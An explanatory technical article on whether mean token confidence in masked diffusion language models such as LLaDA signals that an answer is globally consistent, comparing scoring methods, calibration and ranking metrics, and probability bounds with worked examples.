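# Does mean token confidence show that a model's whole answer is consistent?

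## What do "mean token confidence" and "global consistency" mean?

A masked diffusion language model writes by filling in blanks. It starts with a row of hidden positions, predicts all of them at once, keeps some of the predictions, and predicts the rest again until no blanks remain. Each prediction has a probability. Mean token confidence is the average of these probabilities over a finished answer, and it takes almost no extra computation.

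An answer has global consistency when its parts fit together. A high mean token confidence could be read as a sign of this, because the model sees the words on both sides of a blank. Li, Liu and Zhang (2026) come close to this reading in *The Confidence Paradox*. They argue that on maths problems, the average behaves more like a proxy for "structural consistency" than a probability of being right. *Variational Masked Diffusion Models* (2025) instead classes the usual confidence scores as "token-local metrics", which don't measure how tokens depend on one another.

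### Training and generation

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter masked diffusion model that much of the later research on confidence uses. For each training text, the procedure draws a masking rate $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and then replaces each token by a mask symbol with probability $t$. Sometimes the model gets nearly the whole text to look at, sometimes nearly nothing. For every masked position it outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and training pushes down the following loss:

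$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\sum_{i\in H}\frac{-\log p_\theta(x_i\mid \text{visible tokens})}{t}\,\Bigr]$$

Here $H$ is the set of masked positions, $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts and random maskings. The sum runs only over $H$. If two tokens of a six-token sentence are masked, the sum has two terms, and the model's outputs at the four visible positions don't affect the loss. One common way of computing confidence, discussed later, uses exactly those visible-position outputs. Kim and No (2026) explain in *The Confidence Shortcut* that dividing by $t$ makes up for the smaller number of targets when the masking rate is low.

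Later models still use masked diffusion. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter successor to LLaDA, with the same loss. The main change was more training data, 12 trillion tokens compared with LLaDA's 2.3 trillion. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) scaled masked diffusion up to 100 billion parameters by converting existing left-to-right models. Most published measurements of confidence still come from models with around 8 billion parameters.

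To generate an answer, the user's prompt goes in, followed by a row of masks. In theory the model should choose at random which of its predictions to keep at each step. LLaDA's developers got good results from a different rule, which most of the field now uses in some form and which goes by the name of confidence decoding:

1. At every masked position, find the most probable token and note its probability, $c_i=\max_v p_\theta(v\mid \text{visible tokens})$.
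2. Commit the positions where $c_i$ is highest, that is, fix their tokens. Leave the rest masked.
3. Run the model again with the new tokens visible, and repeat until no masks remain.

The procedure does the easy parts first so that they can support the hard ones. LLaDA's version sets a token's confidence to 1 once it commits the token, so it never masks that token again. *Beyond Block Boundaries* (2026) describes a looser scheme in LLaDA2.1, which works through the answer block by block, commits tokens whose confidence passes a threshold, and can still replace them until it closes the block.

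The number of steps is adjustable. Li and colleagues ran LLaDA with 128 steps on answers of up to 512 tokens, or about four tokens a step. The model cannot base its choice of one token on the others it commits in the same step. The same is true of DiffusionGemma, which falls outside the definition above because it starts from random tokens instead of masks. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that these simultaneous choices can occasionally produce local inconsistencies.

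"Confidence" can also mean more than one thing in step 1. Some decoders use the margin, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and others use entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The choice can greatly affect accuracy. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025), a 6-million-parameter model solved 6.88% of Sudoku puzzles when it filled the cells in random order, 18.51% when it went by the top probability and 89.49% when it went by the margin. A Sudoku cell often has two digits with similar probabilities, and the top probability alone is a poor guide to how settled such a cell is. On Zebra puzzles, another kind of logic puzzle, the model solved about 98% with either criterion. Mean token confidence uses the plain probability, the criterion that did badly on Sudoku.

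Most language models in use are instead autoregressive. They write one token at a time from left to right, each token depends only on those before it, and they do not go back to revise. The survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Li et al., 2026) describes how such a model splits the probability of a whole sequence by the chain rule, $p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$. Multiplying the token probabilities therefore gives the exact probability that the model assigns to the text. A masked diffusion model can use context on both sides of a token, but it has no comparable product. Its training loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ gives only an upper bound on the average negative log-probability of real text.

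### From token probabilities to one score

Token confidence is the probability that the model gives to the token it chose at one position. For an answer of $m$ tokens with confidences $p_1,\dots,p_m$, the mean token confidence is

$$c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i .$$

The formula doesn't specify when to read each $p_i$, and the choice changes the result. Suppose we have chosen when to read them, and the answer is "There are 26 strings."

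| Token | Confidence | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| There | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| are | 0.98 | −0.020 |
| 26 | 0.40 | −0.916 |
| strings | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| . | 0.90 | −0.105 |

The confidences add up to 4.22, so their mean is 0.844. Their product is 0.332, and the fifth root of that, the geometric mean, is 0.802. The logarithms add up to −1.103, or −0.221 per token, and raising $e$ to the power −0.221 gives 0.802 again, so the geometric mean and the average logarithm contain the same information. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models* (Vazhentsev, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) scores an answer by the average negative logarithm of its token confidences, which ranks answers exactly as the geometric mean would.

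The arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean, and it is much less sensitive to a single low confidence. If the confidence in "26", the one token that matters, drops from 0.40 to 0.01, the arithmetic mean falls from 0.844 to 0.766, while the geometric mean falls from 0.802 to 0.383. A single token can move the arithmetic mean by at most $1/m$, whereas one factor near zero pulls the geometric mean towards zero.

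With an autoregressive model, the sum of −1.103 would be the answer's log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole answer. This interpretation doesn't hold for masked diffusion models, although people often apply it to them. Vazhentsev and colleagues point out that these models generally have no exact likelihood that is feasible to compute. Nie and colleagues, who developed iLLaDA, score multiple-choice options by starting with each option fully masked, revealing its tokens one by one, most confident first, and adding up the logarithms of the confidences. They write that the result "is not a likelihood estimate", but they use it because it picked right answers more often than the proper likelihood bound did (76.6% against 74.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations). So a sum or an average of confidences can be useful for choosing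 between answers without being the probability of any of them.

### What counts as a consistent answer

An answer is globally consistent if no part of it contradicts another part or a constraint in the prompt. The word "global" is used because contradictory parts may be far apart, and each may seem fine in its immediate context. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) uses a smaller unit, a pair of sentences that describe the same subject and are logically inconsistent.

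Take the question "A music room has two violins and three ordinary guitars. How many strings are there in all?" A violin has four strings and a guitar has six, so the correct answer is 26.

| Answer | Free of contradictions? | Right number? |
|---|---|---|
| A violin has 5 strings and a guitar has 6. Two violins have 10, three guitars have 18, so there are 28. | Yes | No |
| A violin has 4 strings and a guitar has 6. Two violins have 8, three guitars have 18, and 8 + 12 = 20. | No: 18 has turned into 12 | No |
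| A violin has 4 strings and a guitar has 6. Two violins have 8, three guitars have 16, so there are 26. | No: 3 × 6 is not 16, and 8 + 16 is not 26 | Yes |

An answer can be consistent and still be wrong. The answer that ends on 28 rests on a false belief about violins, but it has no other errors and nothing in the prompt contradicts it. When two statements contradict each other, at least one must be false, but deleting one may not leave a true one. In the 2023 study of sentence pairs, both sentences were false in 63.1% of the self-contradictions that ChatGPT produced.

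*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports many answers from autoregressive models that, like the one that arrives at 26, are correct despite faulty reasoning. Annotators reviewed correct solutions by a 4-billion-parameter model whose training had rewarded only the final answer, and sorted the unsound ones into six types. In one type, called "miracle steps", a muddled derivation breaks off and the right expression appears without justification. The researchers then collected 32 questions on which every correct answer they had checked from this model was unsound. On those questions, the reasoning was also faulty in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both leading models in 2025. Because of how the questions were chosen, these rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

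Unsoundness is broader than inconsistency, and the literature tends to blur the two. For example, dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ is not zero leaves a gap in an argument but doesn't contradict anything. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023) applies the term "self-contradictory" both to steps that contradict each other and to any wrong step that precedes a right answer, so a count based on that definition can be larger than the number of contradictions in the sense meant here.

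People also confuse consistency with agreement between repeated samples, partly because that agreement is usually called "self-consistency". It is measured by asking the same question several times, with some randomness, and counting how many of the answers match. Li and colleagues, for instance, drew five solutions per problem from an autoregressive model and used the share that reached the majority answer as a confidence score. This compares the final answers without checking the reasoning in any solution. Five solutions could all agree on 28 because each gives the violin five strings, or all reach 26 through different arithmetic errors.

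Consistency also has a purely mathematical sense. A masked diffusion model supplies many conditional probabilities, such as that of one token given a second and that of the second given the first. These are consistent if they could all come from a single joint distribution, which assigns probabilities to whole sequences. This is a property of the model, not of any one text, and a model that lacks it can still write an answer without contradictions.

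### How researchers grade a confidence score

A score is calibrated if it matches the actual rate of success: among answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be right. The standard summary of how far a score falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the mean confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_b$ by its size:

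$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_b)-\mathrm{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

Ranking is a separate matter. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Work on uncertainty in generated text often prefers the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. Discard the answers one by one, least confident first, and track the average quality of those that remain. The area under that curve, AUC for short, then goes on a scale between the area for a random order and the area for the best possible order (the "oracle"), as in this formula from *Why Don't You Know?* (2026):

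$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

A PRR of 0 therefore means no better than random, and 1 means ideal. A score that discards the good answers first gets a negative PRR. Vazhentsev and colleagues follow the curve only until half the answers are gone, arguing that hardly anyone would want to discard more. Unlike AUROC, PRR works with graded quality, such as that of a translation, as well as with right and wrong answers, an advantage that *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (2026) also notes.

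Six invented answers are enough to show how far calibration and ranking can come apart.

| Answer | Right? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 4 | No | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 5 | No | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 6 | No | 0.94 | 0.50 |

Score A ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so its AUROC is 1. Discarding the lowest-scored answers one at a time raises the accuracy of the rest from 50% to 60%, then 75%, then 100%. No other order does better, so its PRR is also 1. However, its average is 0.965, and only half the answers are right. With bins a tenth wide, all six answers fall in the same bin, and the ECE is 46.5 percentage points. Score B has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Score A is much easier to fix. Rescaling that preserves the order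 of the answers doesn't change AUROC or PRR, so one can lower score A's values to match its accuracy without affecting either measure, but no rescaling will put score B's answers in the right order.

We can also use these measures to check whether the choice of average matters in practice. On a sample from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Li and colleagues got an AUROC for LLaDA-8B of about 0.855 with the arithmetic mean, about 0.84 with the geometric mean, and about 0.72 with only the least confident token. The last result is a little surprising, because one bad token can ruin a calculation. For the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B, however, the least confident token ranked answers better than the mean did (0.663 against 0.611).

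In nearly all such studies, the column headed "Right?" records only correctness. On the maths problems, Li and colleagues extracted the final number and compared it with the reference solution, so a response like the one that reaches 26 strings despite errors along the way would count as correct. Vazhentsev and colleagues used accuracy for multiple-choice and maths questions, and automatic quality measures for translations, summaries and other text. Neither group checked whether an answer contradicted itself, so their results are indirect evidence about consistency. How indirect depends on the task. If a Sudoku has a single solution, only the correct full grid fits the clues and the rules, so a full grid is consistent exactly when it is correct. In a word problem that states every quantity it needs, a wrong final number nearly always means that some step conflicts with the prompt or with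 arithmetic, but a right one does not prove that every step is sound. A one-line reply to a trivia question has hardly any parts that could contradict each other, and its correctness depends almost entirely on facts about the world.

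## At what moment is the confidence read, and why does that matter?

The probability of a token changes as the model writes, because the model starts with only the prompt and ends with the whole answer as well. Researchers measure this probability at different points in between and tend to call every measurement "confidence".

The example is again "There are 26 strings." In this hypothetical run, the model commits two tokens in the first step, two in the second and one in the third. The table gives invented probabilities for the top choice at each position, with bold type where the model commits a token.

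| Step | There | are | 26 | strings | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.90** | 0.70 | 0.20 (for "24") | 0.60 | **0.85** |
| 2 | 0.99 | **0.98** | 0.35 | **0.90** | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | **0.60** | 0.99 | 0.99 |

### Five readings of one answer

Let $p_i(v\mid z)$ be the probability that the model gives token $v$ at position $i$, given input $z$. The formulas leave out the prompt because it is always part of the input. The finished answer $x$ has $m$ tokens. The partly masked answer at step $t$ is $z_t$, and $s_i$ is the step at which the model commits to a token at position $i$.

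The commit-time score averages the bold values:

$$c_{\text{commit}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(x_i\mid z_{s_i})$$

Here that gives a score of 0.846. Computing it needs no extra model calls because the decoder has already used these probabilities to decide which tokens to keep. But the model has much more context for some tokens than for others. It chose "There" from the prompt alone and "26" with the other four tokens in place. If a long answer has "18" in one line and a contradictory "12" in another, only the confidence in the number the model committed later can reflect the contradiction. If the model commits both numbers in the same step, neither number's confidence can reflect it.

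Some decoders remask a token and fill the position again, so one position can have several confidence readings, one from each time a token was committed there. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) uses all of these readings in its "Model Confidence" before averaging over positions.

One can also average over all $T$ steps. Vazhentsev and colleagues do this with the most probable token at each position, whether or not it ends up in the answer. They use logarithms, but with plain probabilities the score is

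$$c_{\text{steps}}=\frac{1}{Tm}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_v\,p_i(v\mid z_t).$$

It also needs no extra calls, and it comes to 0.801 in the example. It includes the discarded guess "24" and readings from positions that the model has already filled. A token committed in the first step adds $T-1$ readings from later steps, when it was already visible.

For the final-pass score, one feeds the finished answer back to the model with nothing masked, which takes one extra call:

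$$c_{\text{final}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(x_i\mid x)$$

Each token now has the whole answer as context, including itself. The leave-one-out score removes this self-reference by masking each token in turn:

$$c_{\text{loo}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i(x_i\mid x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the answer with only position $i$ masked, and there are $m$ such inputs, so the score takes $m$ model calls. Suppose the final pass gives 0.95 for "26" and 0.99 for everything else, a mean of 0.982. Masking the tokens one at a time might give 0.96, 0.99, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.98, a mean of 0.900. The value for "26" has to match its commit-time value of 0.60, because the model committed that token last and alone, with the same context.

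The last reading is an estimate of the likelihood bound from the training objective. It uses $K$ random maskings. For each one, it draws a number $l_k$ between 1 and $m$, masks a random set $M_k$ of that many tokens, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of the hidden tokens:

$$\ell_{\text{MC}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{m}{l_k}\sum_{i\in M_k}\log p_i(x_i\mid x_{\setminus M_k})$$

"MC" stands for Monte Carlo, which means estimating a quantity by random sampling. The factor $m/l_k$ scales each sum up to the length of the full answer. Suppose one draw hides "are" and "26", with probabilities 0.97 and 0.50, for a scaled sum of −1.81. Another hides everything except "There", with probabilities 0.75, 0.15, 0.62 and 0.86, for a scaled sum of −3.52. The average is −2.66, or −0.53 per token, which is a geometric mean probability of 0.587. The estimate is very noisy with few draws,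 because a draw that hides only "There" would give −0.20 and one that hides only "26" would give −2.55.

| Score | Context for each token | Extra model calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit-time | Tokens from earlier steps | 0 | 0.846 |
| All steps | Whatever is visible at each step, later including the token itself | 0 | 0.801 |
| Final-pass | The whole answer, including the token itself | 1 | 0.982 |
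| Leave-one-out | The whole answer except the token | $m$ | 0.900 |
| Monte Carlo | Random parts of the answer | $K$ | 0.587 (geometric) |

The model and the answer are the same in every row, so a statement like "the model was 98% confident" means little unless we know which reading it refers to. Published descriptions can be misleading. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) gives a confidence formula that conditions each token on all the others, as a leave-one-out score would, but its text describes a single pass over the finished answer, which is the final-pass score. The text also describes taking the probability of the top token at each position, which may differ from the token in the answer.

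They checked how much these choices affect calibration. For LLaDA-8B, averaged over trivia, science and maths questions, the ECE was 0.385 with commit-time probabilities and 0.390 with final-pass probabilities of the tokens in the answer, a much smaller gap than in the invented example. It was 0.433 with the final-pass probability of the top token at each position. The two final-pass measures can differ only where the model ranks another token above the written one, so the final pass must sometimes favour a token that isn't in the answer at that position.

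The moment matters more for ranking answers. On LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA-8B, Vazhentsev and colleagues found that the commit-time score had an average PRR of 0.33 over eight datasets, compared with 0.25 for the all-steps average and 0.26 for the Monte Carlo estimate. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, the model finishes in one step, so the commit-time and all-steps scores are identical and both have a PRR of 0.47. Dividing the Monte Carlo sum by answer length lowered its PRR on GSM8K from 0.23 to −0.02, so the sum's PRR there probably came mostly from answer length, which any mean discards.

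### Scoring sentences before diffusion models

Leave-one-out scoring is older than diffusion language models. BERT, a masked language model that Google released in 2018, could fill gaps in a sentence but could not directly compute the sentence's probability. In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) masked the tokens of a sentence one by one and added up the logarithms of their probabilities. This sum is called the pseudo-log-likelihood. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the leave-one-out score, but with logarithms in place of plain probabilities.

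Leave-one-out scoring worked well for choosing between candidate sentences. When Salazar and colleagues used it with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on more text, to pick among possible transcripts of recorded speech, the share of wrong words fell from 7.26% to 5.05%. They also tested pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. One pair differed only in whether the pamphlets about Winston Churchill "have" or "has" resembled some photographs. The autoregressive model GPT-2 scored "has" higher, perhaps because the singular name comes right before the verb, while BERT scored "have" higher. So a leave-one-out score can detect a clash between words that aren't next to each other, at least in grammar.

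A two-word example shows how pseudo-log-likelihood differs from a true likelihood. GPT-2 gave "San Francisco" a log-probability of −8.693, of which −7.749 came from "San", since very few texts start with that word. RoBERTa's pseudo-log-likelihood was −1.006, because "San" is almost certain when "Francisco" is visible. Salazar and colleagues regard this as a strength, since a phrase doesn't score lower just for being rare. They call the property "self-consistency", meaning how likely each token is given the others. But wrong tokens can also make each other more probable, as when an answer gives the number of guitar strings as 16 in two places.

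The same effect occurs inside words. Suppose a model splits "ukulele" into "uk", "ule" and "le". If only "ule" is masked, the pieces on either side make it easy to guess, so a rare word looks easy to predict. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that this inflates pseudo-log-likelihood. They proposed masking the later pieces of the word along with the target, which brought the scores closer to those of autoregressive models. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) instead masks a fixed number of tokens from the target onwards, either one or six, depending on which did better on each task. The final-pass score has no such protection, because every piece of every word is visible.

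Salazar and colleagues also tried the forerunner of the final-pass score. They took a BERT adapted to the speech data and scored the transcripts without masking anything. On one development set, 7.17% of the words in the original transcripts were wrong. Scoring with masks reduced this to 4.37%, and scoring without them to 5.79%, about half the improvement. The researchers were surprised that scoring without masks helped at all. They suggested that this was because, in BERT's training, about a fifth of the tokens to be predicted are not masked, and the model sees either a random word or the correct one instead. BERT was therefore trained to some extent to predict words it could already see, whereas LLaDA was not, because its loss counts only masked positions.

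### Why a visible token still gives a reading

How useful the final-pass score is depends on where a real model falls between two extremes. A model at one extreme copies whatever token is at each position, so its final-pass score is 1 for any text, even nonsense. A model at the other extreme predicts each token using only the other tokens, so a single call gives the leave-one-out probability of every token. The training loss does not push a masked diffusion model towards either extreme.

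Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, argue that real models are close enough to the second kind. They call their score DiSE and define it as the average logarithm of the final-pass probabilities over a chosen set of positions $U$:

$$\mathrm{DiSE}(X)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i\in U}\log p_i(x_i\mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the prompt and the answer together. When $U$ covers the whole answer, DiSE is the final-pass score computed with log probabilities instead of probabilities.

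Their explanation is about what happens inside the network. For each position, the network holds a list of numbers that begins as a code for the input token and, many layers later, ends as a prediction. In training, the network learns to use the surrounding words to turn the code for a mask into a prediction of the missing word. Zhong and colleagues think much the same happens when the starting point is an ordinary token, because the surrounding words are the same.

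To test this, they replaced one token of a text with a random one and looked at what the model predicted at that position. In 20,000 trials, the original token was among the five most probable in 88.85% of cases and among the top ten in 96.14%. A model that only copied its input could not do this. However, the trials seem to cover few contexts. An appendix describes 20 combinations of text and position with 1,000 random tokens each, which would account for all 20,000 trials. In the worst combination, the original token made the top ten in just over 70% of trials. Even when the original token is in the top five, the random token could still rank first. The score uses probabilities, not ranks, so a wrong token that keeps a high probability at its own position will raise the mean.

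A second experiment tested more directly how close the final-pass score comes to leave-one-out. In 2,509 cases, it compared the full set of predicted probabilities at a position when the input there was the correct token, a mask or a random token. The predictions were much closer to the masked ones when the input was the correct token than when it was a random token. For text that is already right, one call is therefore a fair substitute for masking every token in turn. The approximation is worse when the visible token is wrong, which is when a check would be useful. Yadav and colleagues report that diffusion models give near-maximal scores even to misspellings such as "teh" when the text around them is clean.

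Masking the token has its own problem, because a valid token may be hard to guess. Yadav and colleagues used leave-one-out scores to find and replace mistyped tokens in maths prompts. At a threshold of 0.10, the replacements lowered LLaDA's accuracy from 49.5% to 39.5%, because the method also removed many valid tokens.

### Does the score respond to coherence?

Using LLaDA-Instruct-8B, Zhong and colleagues also compared 15 well-formed sentences with versions in which they had replaced every token with a random one. In other versions, they replaced only ten tokens, at the front, in the middle or at the end, and scored just that region. The natural sentence scored higher in all 15 cases under each of the four conditions. They conclude that the score captures semantic coherence, both across a whole text and within parts of it.

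This is weak evidence about consistency. The scrambled sentences are tokens drawn at random, not real sentences with their words reordered, so they have no grammar or meaning, and almost any measure of fluency would distinguish them from real sentences. A contradictory answer, however, is usually fluent. In "Two violins have 8, three guitars have 18, and 8 + 12 = 20", each clause is good English and the sum is correct, but the sum uses 12 for the guitars instead of 18.

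A better test would compare fluent texts that differ only in whether they contradict themselves, such as the sentence above and a version that ends in "8 + 18 = 26". Even if the contradiction made one or two tokens out of some twenty improbable, the average would barely move. With random tokens, by contrast, nearly every token in the scored region is improbable.

In a second study, Zhong and colleagues compared fluent answers, sorted by whether the final result was right. They used GSM8K, Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target from given numbers, MATH500, which consists of competition problems, and SVAMP, which consists of simple word problems. On all four, correct answers tended to have higher average scores than incorrect ones. The gap was much larger when they scored only the last ten tokens, where the final result usually is.

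### What DiSE achieves in practice

DiSE was better than the Monte Carlo estimate at choosing between multiple-choice options, and it took far less computation. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, LLaDA-Instruct-8B picked the right option 54.2% of the time with DiSE, 47.8% with 32 Monte Carlo samples and 30.6% with one sample. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the figures were 30.1%, 28.6% and 21.2%. These GPQA scores are all close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

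We can learn little from these results about the mean confidence of an answer, because most of the scored tokens are outside the answer. For ARC-Challenge, $U$ contains only the last two tokens of the prompt. The candidate answer comes after them, and the winning option is the one that makes those two tokens most predictable. For GPQA, $U$ contains the last seven tokens of the prompt and the first two of the answer. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the best choice of tokens may vary between tasks, and they leave finding it systematically to future work.

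Their study of uncertainty is more relevant here. They generated five answers to each question, at lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The table gives AUROC for LLaDA-Instruct-8B, averaged over the three lengths.

| Dataset | Monte Carlo, 32 samples | DiSE, whole answer | DiSE, last ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.562 | 0.662 | 0.574 |
| GSM8K | 0.579 | 0.581 | 0.645 |
| MATH500 | 0.546 | 0.529 | 0.616 |
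| SVAMP | 0.605 | 0.595 | 0.712 |
| All four | 0.573 | 0.592 | 0.637 |

The main result, 0.637 against 0.573, comes from the last ten tokens. Averaged over the whole answer, the score is 0.592, and its lead over Monte Carlo comes from Countdown. On the other three datasets it does about as well or slightly worse, though with one model call instead of 32. All of these values are modest. With LLaDA-1.5 the scores are closer together, at 0.592 for the last ten tokens, 0.584 for the whole answer and 0.567 for Monte Carlo. On Dream-Instruct-7B, another masked diffusion model, DiSE averaged 0.544 and Monte Carlo 0.506.

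On three of the four datasets, including the derivation's tokens in the average dilutes the signal from the result's tokens. If the whole-answer mean were a good measure of whether a derivation holds together, the derivation's tokens should add to that signal. With the derivation visible, low confidence in the final number may well mean that the number doesn't follow from the steps. That would be a kind of consistency signal, but it comes from only ten tokens, and averaging over the whole answer mostly obscures it. Countdown is the exception, and since it is also the task closest to a pure constraint problem, its result is a small point in favour of the whole-answer mean.

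The score can also be used to select answers. Keeping the highest-scoring of five answers raised the average accuracy of LLaDA-Instruct-8B from 52.24% to 57.40% when the score covered the last ten tokens, and to 56.16% when it covered the whole answer. Selection by 32-sample Monte Carlo reached 54.82%.

Finally, Zhong and colleagues use the score to choose the length of the answer, which a masked diffusion model normally needs fixed in advance. They start from a complete answer and compute its score. They mask the last 20 tokens, add one more mask at the end, let the model fill them in and compute the score again. Each further round masks one more token. They keep the version with the highest score and stop after four rounds without improvement or after ten iterations in total.

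Average accuracy rose from 52.24% to 53.79% on LLaDA-Instruct-8B and from 53.37% to 54.92% on LLaDA-1.5. Giving the models the maximum length from the start yielded 52.38% and 53.52%, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. But the procedure also gives the model several attempts at the end of its answer and keeps the one with the best score, so part of the gain may come from that rather than from a better length. For LLaDA-Instruct-8B, the procedure increased the average number of model calls from 149 to 215. Stopping after two rounds without improvement took 182 calls and gave nearly the same accuracy, 53.81%.

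## What can token confidence guarantee about the whole answer?

If token confidence is perfectly calibrated, its mean is the expected share of correct tokens. An answer of 200 tokens with a mean of 0.99 then has two wrong tokens on average. But the mean doesn't show how the errors are spread across answers. Every such answer might contain exactly two errors, or 99 in 100 might be flawless and the other wrong in every token.

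### Upper and lower bounds

The mean does limit how often an error can occur. Take $n$ tokens whose confidences $c_1,\dots,c_n$ come from a single model call, with the same context visible for all of them. Token $i$ is wrong with probability $1-c_i$. The chance that at least one token is wrong can't be larger than the sum of these probabilities, since the sum counts every case with an error at least once:

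$$\Pr(\text{at least one wrong})\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-c_i)=n(1-\bar c)$$

Here $\bar c$ is the mean confidence. The tokens also can't all be right more often than the least confident of them is right. Together, this gives

$$1-n(1-\bar c)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{all }n\text{ right})\;\le\;\min_i c_i .$$

Ten tokens at 0.99 are therefore all correct at least 90% of the time. For 200 tokens at 0.99, the lower bound is −1, which guarantees nothing.

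| Tokens | Mean above which there is any guarantee | Mean for a guarantee of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.9995 |
| 512 | 0.998 | 0.9998 |

The lower bound depends on the confidences only through their arithmetic mean, which is a slight theoretical reason to prefer it to the geometric mean. The upper bound is the smallest confidence, which is never above the mean, so the probability that the whole answer is right is never above the mean either. Treating the mean as that probability will therefore usually be overconfident, even if every token is perfectly calibrated. With 200 tokens at 0.99, the probability that the whole answer is right would be 0.13 if the errors were independent, but it could be anything from 0 to 0.99.

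If the reference answers contain no contradictions, an answer whose tokens are all correct contains none either. The lower bound therefore also holds for consistency, but the upper bound does not, because a wrong answer can be consistent.

Both bounds are classical results in probability. *Fast-dLLM++* (Kasa, Dai et al., 2026) proves the lower one and notes that token confidences alone can't give a stronger guarantee. It also shows that if poor calibration makes each confidence up to $\eta$ too high, the lower bound for $n$ tokens falls by $n\eta$. For example, if ten tokens have a reported confidence of 0.99 but a true confidence of 0.97, the guarantee falls from 0.90 to 0.70.

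The bounds apply directly only to tokens that the model commits in the same step, because they require all the confidence values to come from a single context. Most scores for whole answers don't meet this requirement. A commit-time score combines values from many steps, and in a final pass the model rates each token with that token already in its input.

### Nine As and one B

A small example shows that the lower bound can't be improved. Ten cells must contain exactly one B and nine As, and all ten arrangements are equally likely. Each cell is A in nine of the ten arrangements, so a perfectly calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.9 in every cell. If the decoder fills all the cells at once with the most probable letter, the result is ten As, which breaks the rule that there must be one B. The lower bound is $1-10\times0.1=0$, which equals the true probability.

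The mean confidence of this impossible answer is 0.90. A valid arrangement, scored in the same context, has nine cells at 0.9 and one at 0.1, for a mean of 0.82. The impossible answer therefore has a higher mean than all ten consistent ones. With ten cells, a mean above 0.90 would have ruled out an impossible answer, because the lower bound would have been above zero. But that threshold rises with length, and with 200 cells and one B, the impossible answer has a mean of 0.995.

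Now suppose the decoder commits one cell at a time. It sets the first cell to A with a confidence of 0.9. Nine cells remain, and one of them must be B, so the next confidence is 8/9, then 7/8, and so on. When two cells remain, A and B are equally likely in each. Whichever letter the decoder picks determines the last cell, which has a confidence of 1.

| | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
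| Result | Ten As | Nine As and one B |
| Confidences | 0.9 in every cell | 9/10, 8/9, 7/8, … 1/2, 1 |
| Mean | 0.900 | 0.807 |
| Product | 0.349 | 0.100 |
| True probability | 0 | 0.100 |

The slower method always gives a valid answer, and the product of its token confidences is exactly the probability of that answer, but its mean confidence is lower. A leave-one-out score would handle this case correctly, giving every token in a valid answer a 1 and every token in the impossible answer a 0, because the ideal model assigns probability 1 to B in the masked cell when nine As are visible.

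Trained models fail in the same way. *Variational Masked Diffusion Models* trained a small masked diffusion model on pairs of digits in which the second digit is always one more than the first, with 0 following 9. When the model filled both positions in one step, 10.18% of its pairs were valid, about the rate expected from guessing. When it filled them one after the other, 99.97% were valid. In this test, however, each digit has a probability of only about 0.1, so the low mean confidence would have been a clear warning. Mean confidence would also be low in an example that several papers use, a poker hand whose name has two English words. "High card" and "full house" are both possible, and a model that picks the words independently may write "high house", but no first word has a probability much above 1/4. The ten cells are a harder case because their confidence is high.

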